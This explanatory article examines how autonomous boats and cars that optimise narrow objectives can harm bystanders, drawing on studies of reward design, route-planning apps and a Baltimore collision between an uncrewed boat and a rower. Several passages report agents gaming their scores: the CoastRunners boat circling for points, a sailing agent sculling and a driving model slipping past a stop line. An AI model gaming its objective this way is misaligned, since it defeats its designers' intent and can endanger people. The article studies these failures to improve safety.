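# Safety risks from self-driving boats and cars that optimise a narrow objective

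## What does an autonomous navigation system optimise, and what can it leave out?

An autonomous navigation system moves a boat or a car from one place to another without a person at the wheel. It consists of sensors, software and motors. The software usually works by optimisation, which means that it scores possible movements and carries out the one with the best score. Engineers have fitted such systems to cars, survey boats, water taxis and ferries. *milliAmpere* (Brekke, Eide and colleagues, 2022), an overview of research on a prototype ferry in Trondheim, reports that a handful of Norwegian ferries had by then begun to cross automatically in regular service.

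Designers decide what an autonomous navigation system optimises, and they tend to choose quantities they can measure, such as travel time or energy use. The route may also contain swimmers, rowers, whales and seagrass. Whether the vehicle avoids harming them depends on whether somebody has accounted for them in the objective, in what the sensors can detect, or in the safeguards around the system.

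### One crossing, part by part

*Solgenia* is an 8.5-metre water taxi that researchers in Constance, Germany, have converted to steer itself. It carries up to 12 passengers and usually travels at 8 km/h. Homburger, Wirtensohn and colleagues (2025), in *Solgenia*, describe its parts in detail, including the equations. In one experiment the boat crossed about 100 metres of the Rhine to a docking position, in a current of up to 0.7 metres per second. The researchers simulated two obstacles during the crossing, a large excursion ship coming along the river and a rowing boat crossing beside the destination.

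The *perception system* acts first, using a laser scanner (lidar) and a pair of cameras on the roof. A neural network draws a box around each object in the camera image and assigns it a category, and the laser points inside the box give the object's distance and size. The team labelled 1,974 laser scans and stereo images for this purpose, and recorded the training portion over three days. A tracker then links the boxes from one moment to the next, estimates the probability that each object exists, and drops an object when that probability falls too low. The Trondheim ferry has a similar filter, and only confirmed objects reach its planner.

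*Solgenia*'s software predicts movement by enclosing every tracked object in a circle and assuming that the circle will keep its present speed and direction for the next 15 seconds. This assumption is reasonable for an excursion ship but poor for a rower who is about to turn. Newer planners also predict how the other vessel will respond. *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) reports twenty encounters between quarter-scale boats, ten head-on and ten crossing, without a collision or a rule violation. In the head-on encounters, each boat planned half of the avoiding manoeuvre and predicted that the other would do the rest. Because both boats were running the planner, the trials show less about how it would handle a kayaker.

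The *planner* has two jobs, which *Solgenia* gives to two separate programs. The *route planner* picks the path before the boat leaves. It minimises

βT + (1 − β)E

where T is the duration of the trip, E is the energy the propellers use, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. At β = 1 only time counts, and at β = 0 only energy. The plan must also respect the start and end points, the boat's equations of motion, the limits of the thrusters and a latest arrival time. No other boat and no person appears anywhere in this calculation.

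The *local planner* deals with obstacles in the boat's way. It computes the smallest gap it expects between *Solgenia*'s circle and any other circle. If the gap is above 40 metres, the boat keeps to its schedule. If it is below 15 metres, the boat holds its position. In between, the boat slows in proportion, so a gap of 27.5 metres gives half speed. The local planner only brakes the boat along the planned path and never moves it off that path. Homburger and colleagues call the method suboptimal but say it needs little computation. In the extreme case they describe, an obstacle appears suddenly and close by, and the boat is left with a plan it cannot physically follow.

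*Control* turns the plan into propeller speeds and thruster angles while wind and current push the boat about. It is also an optimiser, with a score that adds up how much power the boat uses, how far it is from the plan and how abruptly the thrusters change.

The real boat took 181 seconds and used 130 kilojoules to cross with the two simulated obstacles, compared with 112 seconds and 50 kilojoules without them. Giving way to others therefore increased both travel time and energy use, which the route planner is designed to reduce.

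The Trondheim ferry is the better example of the last part, the *remote operator*. Brekke and colleagues describe a control room on shore, designed to receive the ferry's video, radar and lidar over a private 5G network, where an operator can take over by switching the autonomy off and steering by joystick. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites first experiments on highly automated inland vessels in which takeovers could be expected to last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. At its usual speed, *Solgenia* travels about 44 metres in 20 seconds, slightly more than the distance at which it begins to brake.

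### Objective, penalty, constraint

The formula βT + (1 − β)E is an *objective*, the quantity a system is built to make as large or as small as possible. Researchers who train systems by trial and error call it a reward, and engineers who want it small call it a cost.

A *penalty* is an amount that the designer takes off the score when something bad happens, and enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. A *constraint* is a limit that a plan must respect however much it would gain by breaking it. One of the Trondheim ferry's planners uses both. As a constraint, it discards every candidate movement that would intersect an obstacle. It then gives each remaining movement a penalty that depends on speed and closeness to obstacles, so it can still choose a movement that passes uncomfortably near a kayak if that saves enough elsewhere.

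Whether a system treats a rule as a penalty or a hard limit is seldom visible from outside. The international rules for preventing collisions at sea, known as the COLREGs, require a proper lookout and say which vessel gives way. One common family of collision-avoidance methods, as Christensen and colleagues describe it, simulates a set of courses and speeds and gives each a score that combines collision risk, COLREGs penalties and manoeuvring effort. Such a method can select a course that breaks the rules if it reduces collision risk or effort enough to outweigh the penalty. Designers of safety limits must decide how large the penalty should be and when to replace it with a hard limit.

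A *side effect* is a change to the world that the objective neither rewards nor penalises. Side effects can be harmless. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) uses "negative side effects" for undesired effects that occur in addition to what the system was meant to do. The person affected is often a *bystander*, someone who is neither passenger nor operator.

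Finally, the *operating domain*, which standards call the operational design domain, is the set of places, speeds, weather and traffic in which a system is designed to work. The International Maritime Organization's draft safety code for autonomous ships, which Christensen and colleagues discuss, sets a domain for each automated function and an "operational envelope" for the whole ship. A ship that leaves its envelope should enter a fallback state prepared in advance and notify its operator.

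### Why leaving something out amounts to indifference

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sets out the argument that most later work on side effects builds on. Its example is a robot that must move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going round takes time and breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. More generally, an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects", and the system may then cause a major disruption for even a tiny advantage at its task.

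*Solgenia*'s formula illustrates how a system can be indifferent to a harm that its objective omits. With β set to 1, the formula ranks routes by duration. If one route takes 110 seconds and runs through a bathing area, and another takes 111 seconds and goes round it, the formula ranks the route through the bathing area first, whether the area holds one bather or fifty. No amount of harm can change this ranking because the formula doesn't take it into account. The same can happen in any system that searches for the best score, even if it doesn't learn and isn't very intelligent.

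One premise is that changes the objective does not score will tend to be bad. Amodei and colleagues argue that people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so a disruption is more likely to spoil something than to improve it. This seems right for harbours and streets, and perhaps more so for reefs and feeding grounds, although people did not arrange those.

The other premise is that designers cannot list every vase. They can add a penalty for breaking a particular vase they worry about, but the robot might disrupt so many other things that Amodei and colleagues doubt anyone can identify them all and set a penalty for each. Designers could instead penalise any "change to the environment", but the simplest version of this penalty, which measures the distance from the starting state, would give the robot a reason to resist changes that other people make.

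In practice, a boat does not run on a route formula alone. *Solgenia* would brake for the bathers if its cameras and lidar detected them. But the added layers have omissions of their own. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe an autonomous car whose designers carefully tested that it yields to pedestrians and obeys traffic rules. The car may still drive fast through a puddle and drench people on the pavement, because driving through at speed is optimal for travel time. Its model includes pedestrians as things to avoid hitting, but takes no account of the splash.

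### Side effects and exploited scores

In the puddle case, the car does its job but causes harm beside its route. A badly written score can also let a system collect points without doing its job, which Amodei and colleagues call reward hacking.

The best-known example is a boat in a video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the racing game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a score. Players understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that the points would reflect the aim. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round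 the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

The episode is a decade old and put nobody at risk, but it remains useful because it shows both faults. The agent exploited the score by circling, and its collisions with other boats were side effects that evidently lowered its score too little to change its behaviour. A large penalty for collisions might have produced a careful boat that still never finished the race.

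A milder case involved a physical boat. MARIN, the Dutch maritime research institute, trained agents to sail an Optimist, a small children's dinghy, towards an upwind target, and demonstrated the result in its test basin in November 2023. A sailing boat cannot head straight into the wind, so it has to zigzag, or tack. The agents controlled the rudder, the sail and a movable weight. Frickel (2024), who leads a simulation and data science team at the institute, explains that this freedom let an agent cheat by sculling, which means waggling the rudder to drive the boat forward. The team penalised unwanted behaviour. One agent made some tacks and then sculled a little at the end, to reach the target quickly with few penalties.

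*Autonomous Sailing with Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* (Bink, 2024), a master's thesis from the same project, lists every term in the score. The system earned 2,000 points for reaching the target, lost 3,000 for leaving the basin's boundaries or heeling beyond 36 degrees, and lost 1,000 for running out of time. Smaller terms rewarded closeness to the target and penalised rapid movements of the rudder, sail and weight. All of these amounts are finite, including the penalty for nearly capsizing, so none of them acts as a constraint.

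Bink ran the same training four times in simulation. In one run, the agent took a more direct line upwind and seems to have learned to scull despite the penalty on rudder movement, most clearly in the first 20 seconds of the episode Bink examined. This agent had the lowest total reward of the four, so sculling was not the best strategy even under the reward as written, but the penalty was too weak to remove the habit. The agent's success rate was only slightly lower than the others', so it did little to reveal the problem. The sculling agent reached the target in 95.8 percent of its training attempts, compared with 97.0 to 98.2 percent for the others. Bink found the habit by looking at the rudder angles, and added a separate measure to detect it.

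### Three places where something can go missing

A bystander can be missing from the system's *objective*, as the splashed pedestrians were, even if the sensors work perfectly and the software does what its designers specified. Better cameras would not help, because the objective does not use the extra information they would provide.

A system can also leave out a bystander by failing to recognise them. The score may heavily penalise hitting a swimmer, but the penalty applies only if the perception system detects one. Amodei and colleagues similarly distinguish a wrong objective from a correct objective combined with insufficient or poorly curated training data. Radar reflects weakly off kayaks and small wooden or fibreglass boats, which is one reason the Trondheim ferry also carries lidar. Lesy, Herremans and colleagues (2025), in *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)*, point out that bridges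 and port buildings can block sensors and create blind spots. A system can also miss what an object means. A diver-down flag signals that there are people under the surface, yet Christensen and colleagues note that conventional systems work with positions, shapes and a narrow list of categories, and that their detectors have not been trained on such flags. Gaps of this kind can make a vehicle too timid as well. In Boston, seagulls that stood their ground in the road stopped autonomous cars until engineers added the knowledge that a car can edge forward and startle the birds.

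The last place where problems can arise is the safeguards, which include the remote operator, the fallback state, the speed limit, testing before launch and the rule about where the boat may go. These exist because the objective and the sensors will sometimes fail, but a safeguard that exists on paper can work poorly in practice. Christensen and colleagues cite a controlled study in which operators did worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one, and in which a response time of 20 seconds instead of 60 materially affected takeovers. As of late 2025, they knew of no published demonstration of one person reliably supervising several vessels in realistic conditions.

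The three can occur together but have different remedies, so each is worth asking about separately after an accident such as the collision between an autonomous boat and rowers in Baltimore.

### Boats that only follow waypoints

Much of the vocabulary above comes from machine learning, but many working boats don't use machine learning at all. An operator marks points on an electronic chart and the boat goes from one to the next. *High-Resolution Water Sampling via a Solar-Powered Autonomous Surface Vehicle* (2025) describes survey boats that do this with satellite positioning, motion sensors and simple feedback controllers. In the interviews behind *The Evaluation for Usability Methods of Unmanned Surface Vehicles* (2025), users widely considered setting waypoints, usually joined by straight lines, the most fundamental function of an uncrewed surface vessel. Larger systems often use planners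 without machine learning too. According to *RiverVLN* (2026), such methods appeal to engineers because their geometric limits can be interpreted and linked directly to the vessel's motion and safety margins.

These boats can leave out the same things. The controller's objective is, in effect, to stay close to the line, and whoever drew the line has already weighed time against everything else, perhaps without realising it. The boat may have no way to recognise people, since satellite positioning and motion sensors don't detect them. One of the water-quality boats navigated accurately in the field but still needed better obstacle avoidance, even though it carried AIS, the radio system on which ships broadcast their positions. AIS doesn't detect swimmers, because they don't broadcast. According to the interview study, waypoint navigation requires accuracy of under a metre, or even centimetres,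 and operators seldom have charts that good in waters that keep changing. Safety therefore depends mostly on the safeguards, and on a simple survey boat the main safeguard may be one person on the bank with a remote control.

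## How does a missing or underpriced term in the objective lead to harm?

If the objective leaves out a harm, that harm doesn't affect how the vehicle scores its options. If the penalty for a harm is too small, it can change the vehicle's choice only when two options otherwise have almost the same score.

### Two routes across a bay

A hypothetical boat carries passengers across a bay at 20 km/h. It can take a 4 km route through a bathing area and a seagrass meadow, or a 6 km route that avoids both. The trips take 12 and 18 minutes, so a planner that minimises time sends the boat through the bathing area on every trip.

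Suppose the designer adds a penalty of 60 minutes for hitting somebody, so that a collision worsens the score as much as arriving an hour late. Suppose also that one crossing in 1,000 through the bathing area ends in a collision. A planner that weighs the penalty by the probability of a collision adds 60 × 0.001 = 0.06 minutes to the short route, which is less than four seconds. The short route still scores better by almost six minutes.

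| Penalty for a collision | Score of the short route | Score of the long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.00 min | 18 min | Short |
| 60 min | 12.06 min | 18 min | Short |
| 600 min | 12.60 min | 18 min | Short |
| 6,000 min | 18.00 min | 18 min | Tie |
| 10,000 min | 22.00 min | 18 min | Long |

The planner switches to the longer route only when the penalty multiplied by the probability of a collision exceeds the six minutes saved. With a probability of one in 1,000, the penalty must be above 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours, which is also the time the boat saves, on average, between collisions. A 60-minute penalty may have seemed severe to the designer because it is five times the length of the trip, but with that penalty the planner would keep choosing the short route until the probability of hitting someone reached one in ten.

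The planner's estimate of the risk matters as much as the penalty. If the estimate is ten times too low, the threshold rises to 60,000 minutes, so the 10,000-minute penalty in the last row no longer keeps the boat away from the bathers.

A collision penalty, however large, protects the seagrass only while people are swimming beside it. With a penalty of 10,000 minutes, the boat takes the long route to avoid the bathers and so also avoids the meadow. In winter, when nobody swims, the collision risk falls to zero, the short route scores 12 minutes again, and the boat goes back over the meadow. The objective needs a separate term for the seagrass, or the chart needs to mark the meadow as a closed area.

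### What researchers' reward functions for cars leave out

In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) looked for mistakes of this kind in published research on reinforcement learning, where the objective is a reward function that gives or takes points at each moment of a drive. The 19 publications they reviewed included every paper on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving that they had found at a top robotics or machine-learning venue when the survey began, plus some from respected venues that specialise in driving.

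Knox and colleagues chose ten of these for close study, arbitrarily by their own account. This took a lot of correspondence, because only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, the conditions that end a drive, the length of a time step and the discount factor, which makes later points count for less. They then applied eight checks, treating a failure on any of the first five as a fault in the reward function and a failure on any of the last three as a warning.

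| Check | What counts as a failure | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Points for behaviour that the designer thinks helpful, with no guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged | 13 of 19 papers gave such points |
| Preference order | The function ranks two drives differently from how people would | 7 of 9 functions ranked a crash above staying parked |
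| Risk tolerance | The function favours driving at a crash rate that people would not accept | All 9 failed |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour that the reward encourages | Nothing catastrophic, one clear mild case |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters earns and loses nothing | All 10 lacked at least one |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusts the reward until the learned behaviour looks right | All 8 whose authors described their process |
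| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem | 9 of 10 papers |

The 2021 preprint of *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues) classed a missing attribute only as a warning, but the journal version classed it as a fault. The change seems right for a case like the seagrass, where the planner follows its objective exactly and nobody may notice the damage for years.

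To judge what was missing, Knox and colleagues listed what a drive affects: progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience, and things outside the vehicle, such as pedestrians, cyclists, the road and the climate. The functions most often covered progress, time and collisions. They admit that this check is highly subjective, since there is no agreed full list.

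The preference check, which is easier to verify, compares a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Knox and colleagues assume that everyone with a stake would prefer the parked car. One of the ten functions was for a task in which collisions seemed impossible. Of the other nine, seven scored the crash higher than staying parked.

One of the seven reward functions came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. As Knox and colleagues reconstruct it, the function gives the car one point for each metre towards the destination and takes off 0.00002 points for a total wreck, the amount it earns for moving a fiftieth of a millimetre. On a 1 km route, crashing about halfway scores 501, staying parked scores 0 and completing the trip scores 1,003. Another function gives up to five points per tenth of a second for speed and takes off ten for a collision,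 so about two-tenths of a second at the top-scoring speed offsets a collision.

These functions score a completed trip above a crash, but they also score any driving above none. A car trained on one has no reason to stay parked in severe weather, as people sometimes do. However, one of the seven was written for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that nobody should judge it by real-world standards. Without it, the count is six of eight.

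### How much risk a reward function accepts

Two functions ranked the parked car above the crash, but this alone says little about how much risk they accept. Knox and colleagues measure that with an *indifference point*, the success rate at which driving and staying parked have equal scores. If *p* is the probability that a trip succeeds and *G* is the total score of a drive, then at the indifference point

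G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose that a successful trip scores +10, staying parked scores 0, a crash scores −90 and a trip is 10 km long. Then 0 = 10p − 90(1 − p), so p = 0.9. The car completes nine trips for each crash. Knox and colleagues convert this into distance by adding the half trip that the car drives before it crashes:

(p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length = (9 + 0.5) × 10 km = 95 km per crash

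A car scores higher by driving than by staying parked only if it crashes less often than once every 95 km. With the other values unchanged, this break-even distance in kilometres equals the size of the crash penalty plus 5. A designer who wanted the car to stay parked unless it could cover 100,000 km between crashes would therefore need a penalty of almost 100,000 points, compared with a reward of 10 for finishing a trip.

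The two functions that passed the preference check would allow one crash every 0.11 km and every 1.02 km. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far Americans drive per police-reported collision in the age group with the worst record, 16- and 17-year-olds, and multiplied that group's risk by 37 to account for drunkenness. Under the stricter of the two functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as this drunk teenager and still be acceptable. None of the nine functions required safer driving than the teenager's.

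The comparison is rough because the two functions come from simulated tasks on paths of about 20 and 40 metres, at junctions and bends, where there should be more collisions per kilometre than on an ordinary drive. Police reports also miss minor collisions. These differences are probably too small to explain a 2,000-fold gap.

Choosing the right penalty size is harder when the terms have different units, such as minutes and injuries. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, and note that government agencies already do this for small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life was $11.6 million in 2020.

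If every collision in the bay kills a swimmer, the figure gives the short route an expected cost of 11,600 dollars per crossing. The route saves six minutes, so it would be worth taking only if an hour of the boat's time were worth at least 116,000 dollars. The 60-minute penalty for a collision implies that an hour is worth 11.6 million dollars. Even if only one collision in a hundred were fatal, and the others cost nothing, the hour would have to be worth at least 1,160 dollars. The method works only if somebody has priced the outcome, and a price for a seagrass meadow would be much easier to dispute.

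### The objection that a heavily penalised car never moves

Researchers kept collision penalties small because a car that learns by trial and error drives badly at first. If the penalty for each collision is large, the algorithm may settle on standing still, because that scores better than driving at its current skill. The car then gathers no more experience and never improves.

Knox and colleagues accept that this happens but deny that it justifies a low penalty. A learner can start from a policy that already drives tolerably well. The right training penalty also depends on how well the car currently drives, so one that suits a beginner will be too low once the car drives better. Knox and colleagues therefore propose setting the true penalty at a level suited to real roads, starting training with a much smaller one and raising it to the true value as the car improves.

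This answers the objection in principle, but Knox and colleagues did not train a car this way, and they list a demonstration as future work. The worry about immobility still shapes reward functions. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, gave progress a high weight partly because a low one risked producing a car that always stands still. Other designs may make immobility more likely. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a small bonus for every moment without a collision among the terms researchers use, and a parked car would receive that bonus too.

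### When a collision scores better than waiting

Many objectives penalise time to keep the vehicle from dawdling. Suppose a car loses 0.1 points for every second of a trip and 100 points for a collision, and that a collision ends the trip. A fallen tree blocks the lane and the car cannot go round it. Waiting for 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes, loses as many points as driving into the tree. If the wait will be longer than that, the car scores higher by driving into the tree at once.

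If the planner could predict the delay, it would not wait the 17 minutes. Points already lost don't affect the comparison, so a planner that expects the tree to stay for an hour scores best by hitting it at once. A human driver would wait or turn back.

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the blocked-road case to Knox and colleagues and blame the way designers combine reward terms. Most of the functions they reviewed add the terms together. Many also give every collision the same penalty, whether it is a slow bump or hitting a pedestrian at speed.

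With published reward functions, a collision can lose fewer points than waiting after much less than 1,000 seconds. One function in Knox and colleagues' collection takes off 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 10 points for a collision, so this happens after only 10 seconds, or a second or two later with the paper's own discount factor. Another takes off 0.05 points per second and 10 for a collision, so it would happen after 200 seconds. The problem never appears in the simulator, which ends each drive after 20 or 60 seconds, but a real road has no such time limit.

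### A reward that charges for risk before the crash

Abouelazm and colleagues tried to fix this fault in their 2025 paper. They argue that a penalty at impact does not penalise the risky decisions that lead to it, and that adjusting the weights may reduce the conflict between safety and progress without resolving it.

In their design, the drive ends when the car collides, leaves the road or reaches the goal, and at that moment the car is scored only for that event. It loses 25 to 50 points for a collision, depending on its speed, and 50 for leaving the road. It earns 25 or 50 for reaching the goal, depending on how well it has kept its position in the lane. There is no penalty for running out of time, since a car may have good reason to wait at a junction.

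At each step of the drive, the car earns up to one point for progress. It loses points for breaking traffic rules, taking risks, straying from a target speed or the middle of the lane, and moving jerkily. Progress and risk have the same weight. Straying from the target speed or the middle of the lane has a quarter of that weight, and jerky movement has a sixteenth.

The risk term has two parts. The first penalises the car for coming closer to another vehicle or obstacle than a fixed clearance of about 2 metres lengthwise and half a metre to the side. The second calculates a clearance from the speeds of both vehicles, using an adapted version of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of formulas for safe distances. If the car is following another, for example, the formula assumes that the leader brakes as hard as it can, while the follower accelerates for 0.3 seconds and then brakes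 gently. For vehicles on crossing paths, the penalty depends on the time left before a collision, up to seven seconds. Each penalty is highest where a collision is unavoidable and falls towards zero at the desired clearance. If several vehicles are nearby, only the riskiest counts.

Abouelazm and colleagues tested the design in the CARLA simulator at junctions without traffic lights. They trained cars equipped with a camera and lidar at seven junctions and evaluated them at three others. The most informative comparison is between the complete reward and the same reward without the risk term.

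| Traffic density | Collisions without risk term | Collisions with risk term | Off the road without risk term | Off the road with risk term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% | 19.6% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% | 30.5% | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% | 38.8% | 0.0% | 12.8% |

Abouelazm and colleagues report that collisions fell by an average of 21%. This figure is in percentage points, as collisions fell from 50.7% of drives to 29.6%, a reduction of about two-fifths. Average speed rose slightly in the lightest traffic and fell slightly in the densest, so the cars did not avoid collisions by crawling.

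Almost half of the gain disappears if leaving the road also counts as a failure. The share of drives in which the car left the road rose from almost none to an average of 9.7%, and a car that leaves the road can end up on a pavement. The penalty for leaving the road is at least as large as the penalty for any collision, so the size of the penalty alone does not explain the increase. The trained cars were probably also making mistakes.

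Even the best version of the system collided in 38.8% of drives through dense traffic, far too many for use on a road. The risk term covers other vehicles and static obstacles, but Abouelazm and colleagues left out yielding to pedestrians at crossings because other work had dealt with it. A stationary car also still loses 0.125 points per step for falling short of the target speed, so 200 steps of waiting lose as many points as the slowest collision. Whether that matters depends on how long a drive may last.

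### Harm without a collision

A better collision term does not help people whom the vehicle harms without hitting them. Route services such as Google Maps and Waze are a large-scale example, although a person usually does the driving. *When Accidents Become Design Choices* (Lorente Martínez) describes a simplified version of such a service. The map is a network of places joined by roads, each road has a cost, and the software searches for the path with the lowest total cost between two places. It plans each driver's trip separately and treats other traffic as part of the surroundings. The cost does not account for the people who live along the road.

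The result is *rat-running*, in which drivers leave a congested main road for narrow residential streets. Hall Lane in Newtown, Connecticut, is too narrow in places for two cars to pass and normally carries 125 to 150 vehicles a day. According to Communications of the ACM's *You Can Get There From Here*, the local police chief says that the apps sent 600 drivers down it whenever an accident or other problem delayed traffic on the nearby interstate. Some drove lorries with 50-foot trailers, and at least three heavy vehicles grounded and needed towing. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) notes that these diversions sometimes save almost no time, while the traffic can endanger children outside schools and block access to hospitals.

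Since the software takes account of travel time, residents and towns have learned to deter through traffic by slowing their streets. Berkeley, in California, put giant flowerpots in intersections. Slower traffic shows up in the apps' data, which makes the street less attractive as a shortcut. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets* describes French towns reducing speed limits from 50 to 30 km/h for the same reason. Some residents of Los Angeles reported crashes that had not happened, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2016). Newtown made Hall Lane one-way.

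These defences also slow down the people who live there, and they work only as long as the street stays slow. Choosing routes by speed can be dangerous when a road is empty because of a hazard. During the Los Angeles wildfires of 2017, some navigation apps detected empty roads and directed drivers into the danger zones.

It is less certain how much of the traffic the apps cause. *Navigation Apps Lead to String of Crashes* (Segarra, 2018) reports that residents of one of the steepest streets in Los Angeles blamed the apps for a string of crashes. But the city's transport department, which receives data from Waze, told New Hampshire Public Radio that it could not name any one reason for the increase in cut-through traffic. The sociologist Antoine Courmont told AlgorithmWatch that drivers already had a habit of taking shortcuts, which the apps extend. The surges in Newtown coincide with delays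 on the interstate, which fits the complaint about the apps well, but the figures are a police chief's estimates and nobody has published a controlled comparison.

Adding the missing term would be difficult for commercial and practical reasons. Lorente Martínez points out that a company that sent its users on slower routes for the good of others would lose them to a competitor that did not. Ismaeel Babur, a researcher at Berkeley, would like software to route residents and through drivers differently, but says that routing by purpose is much harder. Under a French decree of August 2022, local authorities can use a national database to mark minor roads that should not take diverted traffic, and route services can consult it.

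A car that splashes pedestrians is a smaller example of the same fault. Suppose there is a 20-metre puddle beside a bus stop. Driving through it at 30 km/h drenches everyone waiting, while slowing to 15 km/h splashes them much less and takes only 2.4 seconds longer. Saisubramanian and colleagues think few operators would withdraw a car from service over this, but argue that such harms deserve attention because they are frequent and easy to overlook. They add that the harm can be unavoidable, when every road to the destination has puddles. Someone then has to decide how much delay is acceptable to keep pedestrians dry, and Saisubramanian and colleagues would ask the users. But users are inside the car, so they may tolerate more splashing than the people at the bus stop would.

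### Do the research results apply to commercial vehicles?

The functions that Knox and colleagues examined are at least five years old, and researchers wrote them for simulators, where a crash harms no one. Their results cannot show that seven in nine commercial cars have an objective that ranks a crash above staying parked. Companies seldom publish their objectives, and a commercial planner normally has hard limits and fallback systems that a research function lacks. A faulty reward also does not guarantee bad driving, because a well-trained car may learn to complete its trips safely and so earn the highest score.

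The same reasoning applies to conventional planners, because they also add up terms and choose the plan with the best total. Abouelazm and colleagues say in their 2024 review that the limitations they found extend to the objectives of systems built from separate perception, planning and control modules.

More recent research shows that hand-set numbers are still common, but some of the old faults have gone. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) evaluates a car's driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds. If the car collides or leaves the drivable area by more than half a metre, the whole stretch scores −5, however much progress the car made, and it gets no credit for what might have followed. A car that stands still scores close to zero because it makes no progress, so it ranks above one that crashes, as people would want. However, the penalty is the same whether the car hits a pedestrian or a parked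 van.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) describe the published case closest to a real deployment in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained driving software in simulation on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they intend to put it in a real car. Many simulated vehicles learned together, each gaining points for reaching waypoints and losing points for collisions, leaving the road and crossing the stop line at a red light.

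On the map, the stop line covers only the lane that enters the junction. The software learned to swing into the oncoming lane, pass beside the line and drive through the red light without a penalty. When Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations by one of their models, they attributed about 16% to this manoeuvre. Most of the rest came from a difference between their rule and the benchmark's for cars already past the line when the light changed.

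The same software had no term for stop signs, because the map records stop and give-way lines as one kind of line, give-way signs are much more common in Tartu, and the team did not want the car to stop needlessly. In 117 stop-sign violations, the car usually had nobody to give way to or stopped in the wrong place, but in 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The simplification was reasonable for one city but left out something that mattered elsewhere.

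Sisask and colleagues believe that Gigaflow, an earlier system, treats red lights very similarly, yet it committed very few red-light violations. A trained car therefore does not always use a loophole, and designers have to test its driving as well as check the formula to find out whether it will.

Commercial driverless cars have already caused a nuisance without crashing. In 2026, residents of a dead-end street in Atlanta complained that empty Waymo robotaxis kept driving in, turning round and leaving. One resident told WSB-TV that 50 had come through between six and seven in the morning, when children were getting on the school bus (*Empty Waymos invade Atlanta neighborhood, circle cul-de-sac for hours with no passengers*). After somebody put a child-safety sign in the road, eight cars got stuck trying to turn round.

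Waymo said it stages cars where people often hail them and had worked with its fleet partner to fix the routing, according to Fox News' *Waymo driverless cars overrun Atlanta neighborhood*. Residents of Westchester in Los Angeles also complained that June about Waymo cars parking on their streets at all hours, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents* (2026). The pattern fits a system that places cars close to likely passengers and applies little or no penalty for the street where they wait. But Waymo has not published the objective, and a mapping error or a poor choice of staging area could have produced the same behaviour. In Atlanta, the software did not correct the problem itself; Waymo changed the routing after hearing about it from neighbours.

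People who cannot see a vehicle's objective usually judge it by its results, but the common measures also leave things out. Knox and colleagues looked at miles per collision, miles per fatality and miles per disengagement, where a disengagement means that the automated system switches off or a safety driver takes over. Each measure covers only two of the eight kinds of outcome they list, the distance travelled and one unwanted event. Fifty empty cars driving around a cul-de-sac would improve all three figures by adding miles without adding any of these events.

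## What has happened when autonomous boats met people on the water?

Accident investigators in the United States and the United Kingdom have examined three collisions between small uncrewed boats and boats with people aboard. They happened on the Patapsco River in Baltimore on 7 August 2024, on Lake Erie three days later, and in a North Sea wind farm on 19 September 2025. Nobody died. In both American cases the uncrewed boat was following waypoints and had no working means of giving way, and the people watching it did not prevent the collision. The British investigators have not yet explained the North Sea case.

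### Baltimore: a test with collision avoidance switched off

The US Coast Guard identifies the uncrewed boat in Baltimore as VICAR 602 in its investigation report. The boat was 16 feet (about 5 metres) long and was taking part in a 72-hour test, looping between two waypoints at 6 knots (11 km/h). At that speed, it would cover about 800 km in 72 hours, passing the same stretch of river many times, day and night.

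The test team had switched off VICAR 602's collision avoidance system because a second boat, carrying observers as a human safeguard, was close enough to trigger it and disrupt the test. The observers' boat had a reduced crew and was just north of the collision site, according to a Coast Guard notice reprinted in Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull*.

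A rower from a local club was on the river in a 27-foot (8-metre) scull, a narrow and very light rowing boat. VICAR 602 kept to its loop and cut the scull in half. The rower had jumped into the water moments before the impact.

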